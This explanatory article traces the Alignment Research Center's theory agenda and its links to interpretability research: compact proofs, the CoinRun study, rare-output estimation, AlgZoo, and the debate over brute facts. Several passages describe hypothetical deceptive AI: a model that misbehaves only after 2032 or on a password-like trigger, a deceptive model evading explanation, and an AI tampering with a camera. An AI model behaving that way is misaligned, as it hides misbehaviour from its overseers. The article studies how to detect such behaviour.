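The team next studied networks with neurons. They found that a network that does modular addition approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up boxes, one for each neuron. The guarantees were still loose because the researchers didn't understand why the errors from boxes that were too big or too small mostly cancelled out. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross extended the work to a broader family of mathematical operations in a paper that ML Anthology lists under the 2025 ICLR conference. Gross told Filan that the techniques for limiting errors had carried over unchanged from the first project.

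In early 2025 Gross was advising a project on crosscoders, a tool that looks for features across all of a model's layers at once. It began by reproducing an Anthropic result on how a model's features change when researchers train it to misbehave in rare situations. Gross expected that full proofs would almost certainly give useless guarantees for such models. He hoped instead to measure how much the features interact, which a list of features doesn't show. He hadn't yet worked out whether a proof based on crosscoders would be shorter than running the model on all the data.

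The connection to Anthropic is thus that Gross's group used Anthropic's research, which isn't evidence that Anthropic's interpretability team took up compact proofs. People outside the companies did show interest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging how accurate and simple an explanation is, and Jaburi, an independent researcher, presented the method in the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars. ARC kept working on estimates, aiming to match the accuracy of sampling rather than to prove guarantees.

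Gross didn't expect useful proofs about large models as companies now deploy them. He saw no fundamental obstacle if developers were willing to change their models to make proofs easier, but thought this would take a lot of work. He thought it was much easier to prove things about the code an AI writes than about the AI itself, and he and Agrawal were founding a start-up to produce proofs about such code.

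## From OpenAI's interpretability team to ARC's theory team

While Gross's team worked on its proofs from outside ARC, Jacob Hilton, an experienced interpretability researcher, was on ARC's staff. He had earlier studied a neural network at OpenAI under Chris Olah's guidance, and he ran ARC while Christiano worked for the US government. He is the most direct personal link between an interpretability team and ARC's theorists, and ARC shifted its focus towards explaining trained networks around the time he arrived.

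### A half-blind video game player

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020), by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, examined a network that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Hilton was the main contributor. Olah did the first exploratory research, came up with many of the ideas and guided the project.

The network takes in one small image at a time and outputs a move and an estimate of its chance of reaching the coin. To find which objects on the screen raised or lowered that estimate, the researchers used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that produced it. They gradually raised all the activations in one layer from zero to their real values and added up each one's effect on the estimate along the way. They then combined these effects into a few features and looked for the images where each feature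 was strongest. Some features responded to coins, others to enemies or buzzsaws.

This let them see the network's mistakes. Its estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because it mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

To test their explanation, they tried to blind the network to particular objects, using a method Nick Cammarata developed. They found the direction in the activations that corresponded to buzzsaws and changed the next layer's weights so that the layer ignored anything along it. If they had understood the feature correctly, the edited network would run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. They made a second version that was blind to enemies moving left. The table shows how often each network failed, by cause, over 10,000 levels.

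| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits did what the researchers had predicted. Enemies can turn round, which may be why the last network also hit more enemies moving right. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game itself, the original network failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the edit had removed only about two fifths of the network's ability to avoid buzzsaws. Further edits never removed much more than half of this ability without damaging something else, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Greenblatt later complained that interpretability researchers often mistake one mechanism for the whole explanation,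 but these researchers checked and reported that they had found only part of it.

They also found that a network had to see many different levels before its features made sense. Two researchers rated the features of networks trained on different numbers of levels, and on average could interpret about 20% of them after training on 100 levels and 84% after 100,000. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers stopped collecting them once the trend seemed clear. They still considered the link between varied training and understandable features "highly unproven".

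At the end of the article, Hilton and colleagues described the research they most wanted to see. It should have some chance of working on much larger networks, and its explanations should be faithful to the model. It should try to explain every essential feature, though they admitted this might be impossible at scale. It shouldn't use much more computation than training the model did.

ARC has similar requirements. It wants explanations that leave no room for hidden misbehaviour, and it wants to find them using a modest fraction of the compute needed for training. The difference is that ARC doesn't need anyone to understand the explanations. So Hilton already had much of ARC's idea of a good explanation before he joined, having developed it or picked it up while working with Olah.

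### When Hilton moved

Hilton must have moved from OpenAI to ARC between August 2022, when he was still an OpenAI employee, and 12 June 2023, when he signed an ARC hiring announcement with Christiano and Mark Xu. He most likely moved in late 2022 or the first months of 2023. In about May 2024 he wrote that he had not worked at OpenAI for over a year. The deep learning curriculum that ARENA later used came out in July 2022, so he wrote it while he was at OpenAI.

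Besides interpretability, Hilton worked at OpenAI on training language models with human feedback and on how their performance changes with size, both after Olah left. ML Anthology's *Leike, Jan* lists a 2022 paper he wrote with Christiano, Jeffrey Wu and others on training models to follow instructions. Hilton and Christiano didn't need Olah to introduce them, because they knew each other's work from OpenAI.

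ARC was working on heuristic arguments before he came. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Xu published their paper on them in November 2022, but had been developing the idea for some time and were already thinking about neural networks. After he came, ARC put more of its effort into particular trained networks. In its June 2023 announcement, ARC still presented the theory team's work as a way to make models report their beliefs honestly. A year later, it described its focus as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, the use of proofs to check computer programs.

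David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, used to tell other safety researchers that the job was "basically mech interp, but in a more principled way". He had heard that some colleagues described it similarly. He said most of the daily work was by then empirical and resembled interpretability.

The timing fits the idea that Hilton changed ARC's direction, especially since Christiano left for the government in 2024 and Hilton wrote most of ARC's public explanations of its research that year. But the theory had also reached a stage where ARC needed examples. ARC was paying for Gross's proofs, with Christiano as an adviser, and theorists might well have turned to small networks even without anyone from OpenAI on the team.

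### Outputs too rare to sample

One of ARC's first experiments in this period dealt with rare events. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers who test it on ordinary inputs before then will never see it misbehave. ARC wanted to estimate the probability of such behaviour without finding an example of it.

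Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried this in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would produce a certain unlikely token on random inputs generated by a precise rule. If the true probability is one in 100 million, a researcher who tries 10,000 inputs will almost certainly never see the token and will estimate zero.

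Importance sampling is the standard remedy. The researcher picks inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for that choice. If an input appears 1,000 times as often in the test as it would by chance, each rare output it produces counts as a thousandth of a case.

Wu and Hilton also tried quadratic logit decomposition, a method based on the presumption of independence. It splits the model's final activations into two parts and treats them as unrelated. Running the model on 1,000 inputs gives 1,000 versions of each part, which the method can pair into a million combinations. Some of these may lead to the rare output even if none of the original inputs did.

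Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but ARC's method did better than ordinary sampling. Redwood had also found that conventional methods beat the ones it had hoped would do better. ARC persisted because importance sampling has to get close to an input that triggers the behaviour. If the trigger is as hard to find as a password, only an analysis of the model's internal workings could reveal the danger. This is a good reason to want such an analysis, but the experiment didn't include a case where it succeeded and importance sampling failed.

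### Doing at least as well as sampling

After these experiments, Hilton's team went back to simpler networks and to theory. Neyman wrote in ARC's *Competing with sampling* that ARC had made faster conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 than at any time since he first interned there in 2022. He credited the more specific goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

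The underlying conjecture, which ARC calls the matching sampling principle, is that for any kind of network and any compute budget, there is a "mechanistic" estimate whose average squared error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same budget. An estimate is mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble those already seen. In its average-case form, the principle applies to networks with random weights. For trained networks, the estimator may also need information about the structure the network has learned.

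Mike Winer, a physicist who works with ARC, explained the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds that 530 do, sampling gives an estimate of 53%. A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that the numbers are independent of each other. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results give no information about the rest, so the estimate barely moves from 50%. The true fraction is very close to 50%, so the mechanistic estimate is much better.

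The estimate would have been much worse if the numbers had been related in a way the estimator didn't know about. ARC believes that some argument must explain any such relation, and that someone can give the estimator that argument. Without this assumption, the method would be only as good as its first guess.

According to Winer, one of the best results of this approach is an algorithm for networks with random weights that are made only of layers of neurons. The algorithm uses cumulants to carry a description of the inputs from layer to layer, and on average it predicts the network's mean output more efficiently than sampling. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since launched a public contest to improve on it.

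But networks with random weights haven't learned anything, and safety researchers care about what a network has learned. Winer admitted that ARC had no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understood, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". Learned structure may also be impossible to recover in practice from a finished network. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no practical analysis of the finished code can reveal anything beyond its inputs and outputs, and a network's weights could be like this. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each structure as it forms, while most interpretability researchers start with a finished model.

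In his talk, Hilton presented the matching sampling principle as a formal definition for mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability researchers have long disagreed about when they have explained a network. Under ARC's principle, they have explained it when they can predict its performance from its weights as accurately, and with as little compute, as they could by running it.

### Three very small networks

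In early 2026 ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks for testing this idea. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and have learned simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC had been studying this task since at least 2024.

| Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | What ARC could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | More than 99.99% | Everything |
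| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less everything |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Some of its neurons |

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. The smallest network finds it by subtraction, using two neurons that change negative values to zero. ARC built a perfect version by hand. Given 3 and then 5, it first stores 3 in one neuron. When it reads the 5, that neuron changes to 5 − 3 = 2, and the other stays at zero because 3 − 5 is negative. A positive value in the first neuron means the second number was larger, so the network picks the first number. If the larger number comes first, the other neuron becomes active and the network picks the second number.

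The trained network does almost the same, but two weightings that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,048, so it can make a mistake when the numbers are nearly identical. ARC used the size of this mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it measured. Tens of thousands of test runs would have given a similar answer, but the calculation took only a handful of operations.

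ARC also used this network to try out surprise accounting, its measure of how much an explanation leaves to chance. To explain the network, the researchers had to check 14 yes-or-no facts about its weights, such as whether each was positive, which added 14 bits. Four comparisons of size added another 4 bits. Two pairs of quantities had to match to within one part in 2,048, or 2¹¹, which added 11 bits each, for a total of 40. ARC says it fully understands a model when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training put into the model, and it thinks 40 is plausibly about right here.

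These totals depend on what the researchers would have expected by default. Hilton acknowledged this about ARC's earlier example of a logical circuit, in which an OR gate took one bit to specify only because ARC assumed that every gate was either an OR or an AND. If ARC had allowed more kinds of gate, the same explanation would have needed more bits. Hilton said in 2024 that this problem was unresolved.

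The largest of the three networks was too complicated to check case by case, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job, much as Hilton had done with CoinRun. One neuron tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Another records how much the latest number raised that maximum. Others store roughly what the maximum would be without one particular number, which is useful because removing the largest number reveals the second-largest. Using a full set of such features, ARC built its own network by hand. It had 22 neurons, compared with 16 in the original, and was right 99% of the time.

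But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in its own version. It had understood five neurons with few important connections, but most of the other eleven had too many. It also couldn't calculate the network's 95.3% accuracy from what it knew, whereas sampling with 10,000 test runs would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

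The description of the five neurons might have satisfied an interpretability team, but the work did not meet the standard set by ARC's theory. ARC called this kind of analysis "relatively traditional mechanistic interpretability" and considered it a warm-up for an automatic method. Hilton's experience is easiest to see in the search for features and the hand-built networks.

### OpenAI after Olah

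Hilton wrote in 2022 that most interpretability research at OpenAI had stopped when Olah and others left for Anthropic. Several of Olah's former team members had stayed, but most were working on other things. The research OpenAI later published took a different direction from ARC's.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what each neuron responded to, based on passages marked with the neuron's activations. It then predicted the neuron's activations on other passages from the description alone. The closer the predictions were to the real activations, the higher the description scored. Only a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

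Cammarata and Gabriel Goh had worked on the CoinRun study with Hilton. Like ARC, the OpenAI team wanted to find and score explanations automatically. But its explanations were English phrases and its scores came from samples of text, and ARC was trying to avoid relying on either. The CoinRun study had also warned against explanations that depend on another model that might badly distort the information, and GPT-4 wrote every description in the 2023 work.

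In 2024 OpenAI turned to sparse autoencoders, and Leo Gao led the project that found 16 million patterns in GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from these patterns, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth as much computing power. By ARC's standards, an explanation that loses this much performance would be far from complete, even if each pattern were easy to understand.

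Gao also led the 2025 work on transformers with almost all their weights set to zero, in which OpenAI found the circuit for closing quotation marks. ARC also found sparsely connected neurons easier to understand, and those were the ones it explained in its 432-parameter model. OpenAI's solution was to train a special kind of network that is considerably less efficient, while ARC wants to explain networks as developers already train them. ARC's approach is closer than OpenAI's to the hope, expressed in the 2020 study, that nobody would have to train models differently to make them interpretable.

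Hilton knew some of the people behind this work well. He had written with Cammarata and Goh, and in 2022 he wrote with Gao about what happens when a model is optimized too strongly against an imperfect reward model. But the main ideas in OpenAI's three projects don't resemble heuristic arguments, and Anthropic and others were already using sparse autoencoders.

The acknowledgements contain little more evidence of contact between the two teams. In October 2024, ARC thanked Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Jeff Wu, a leading member of OpenAI's interpretability team in 2023 and 2024, for comments on an overview of its research. But Fortune (2024) had named Wu in August among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, so his comments aren't evidence of contact with the team that remained. OpenAI's researchers had earlier thanked Hilton for commenting on their weak-to-strong paper, but that paper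 was about supervision.

Hilton has also worked with people at Anthropic. The dblp page *Jacob Hilton* lists a 2025 paper he wrote with Samuel Marks and others on how one language model can pass traits to another through data that seems unrelated to those traits. This collaboration was again on a different subject.

### Mathematicians and physicists

ARC says that most of its successful candidates have a strong theoretical background in a field such as mathematics, physics or computer science. It doesn't require applicants to have worked on alignment before. In its advertisement for fellows on the training programme MATS, ARC asks for mathematical maturity and prefers people who know theoretical physics, theoretical computer science or the theory of machine learning. It also prefers people with basic engineering experience, but doesn't mention experience of interpretability.

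Personal contacts also matter. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* was written by a physicist who met Winer at a workshop on AI and physics in New York. Winer later gave a talk at Yale, where the two had dinner, and invited him to visit ARC. ARC gave him small problems that suited his training in statistical physics. Winer has also suggested giving parts of ARC's agenda to academics who already study the relevant kinds of function. One could extend the work on simple networks to transformers, and another could look at a problem from condensed matter physics. As ARC's problems become more mathematical, it has less need to look for people in neighbouring safety groups.

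This preference isn't new. ARC was already looking for theorists in the hiring announcement Hilton signed in June 2023, so the preference can't show that ARC has moved away from interpretability since then. A degree in mathematics doesn't rule out an interest in the field either, since Hilton's own doctorate is in set theory. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* now lists Wilson Wu, who had extended Gross's proofs to networks that carry out mathematical operations, among the mentors. MATS files ARC under interpretability and says that ARC works on the field's theoretical foundations.

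An interpretability researcher who commented on the October 2024 overview liked many of ARC's ideas, including the attempt to tell whether a model's answer comes from an unusual mechanism, but thought ARC had based a large plan on heuristic arguments with little evidence that they could support it. The critic compared this with Stephen Wolfram's hope of building all of physics on simple grid-based programs, which can be interesting without being the foundation of physics. Similarly, it can be useful to study which parts of a network are independent without expecting this to lead to a universal theory of explanation.

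The critic also wanted ARC's research to be tied more closely to real networks. ARC had no proposal, for instance, for what presumption of independence would describe how an image model recognises the texture of a cat's fur. The critic asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative version of it, in which ARC would work with other interpretability researchers to test its assumptions.

Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began. He conceded that ARC had focused too much on one very specific form of the idea, and said its research had been getting less specific. But he defended the search for a mathematical approach, partly because mechanistic interpretability had so far done little to beat simpler methods at practical tasks. The critic replied that this was too strict a test for a young science, since by the same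 standard Darwin would have deserved no credit until someone used his theory to breed better crops.

The disagreement was friendly, and the two sides had more in common than the comparison with Wolfram suggests. Still, it shows that a working interpretability researcher didn't see ARC's central idea as one the field shared. ARC had taken up interpretability's questions and some of its techniques but hadn't persuaded interpretability researchers to build on its theory.

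### What counts as an explanation of "Obama"

In 2025, Matolcsi, an ARC insider, published a series of posts with ARC's support about its plans and why he no longer believed in them. He said he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's vision and might be misrepresenting it. He recalled that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, while his own estimate was about zero.

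Matolcsi worried most about facts that a model picks up from its training data. For example, GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and most of American history, none of which is inside GPT-2, so an explanation of the network has to include the pairing as a brute fact. But then it could also include "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, and a deceptive model could go undetected. He saw no principled way to decide which brute facts to allow.

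A related problem is how to use limited computation. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't connected the two. A better explanation would derive both facts from gravity. A search that rewards better explanations might therefore run out of computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model doesn't use, before it finds the deception.

Explanations that rely on goals also cause trouble. People can explain why a shop's shelves are full by saying that competent staff want to keep them full, without knowing how the deliveries work. An explanation of a powerful AI's behavior will probably need similar shortcuts. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera.

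Hilton replied that, in his view, the best case for ARC didn't depend on the whole plan. He thought a formal framework that ARC could convincingly apply to neural networks would probably be useful for something, for the same reason that exhaustive mechanistic interpretability would be. This was close to the aim he had set out with Olah's team in 2020. Matolcsi answered that even this smaller goal would run into the problem of brute facts. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem, since developers train real models on real data. He still expected it to become easier once ARC had a clearer notion of an explanation, but thought it was worth working on both at once.

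Christiano gave a bolder answer after returning to ARC in 2026. ARC now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about where the inputs come from. In 2025, it thought it might have to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now hopes to use a chess model's weights to calculate how much losing a queen hurts the model's chances, more accurately than it could by playing out many games.

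For facts about the world, ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the data. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would give ARC no reason to adopt it. Christiano also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. ARC would instead look for one description of the network's learned structure, roughly as long as the network's list of parameters, and use it to answer many questions.

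This deals with Matolcsi's examples more clearly than ARC had before, but it also commits ARC to more. ARC has yet to explain a network with 432 parameters, and under the new plan it would have to explain everything that a network with a trillion parameters has learned. Christiano acknowledged that the agenda now looks much more ambitious. He saw an advantage in this, because if a definite claim about purely computational systems failed, ARC couldn't explain the failure away.

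He described the plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second, which he considers less likely than not, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon was, so a process like the one that trains a network could also explain it. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

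In the same statement, Christiano divided most alignment research into studying how models generalise from training, preventing malicious behaviour and detecting it. He thought the largest exception was ambitious mechanistic interpretability, especially if its explanations were reliable enough to train a model against. He called that approach "quite similar" to ARC's agenda and said people should judge it the same way, but he thought ARC's was significantly more likely to succeed.
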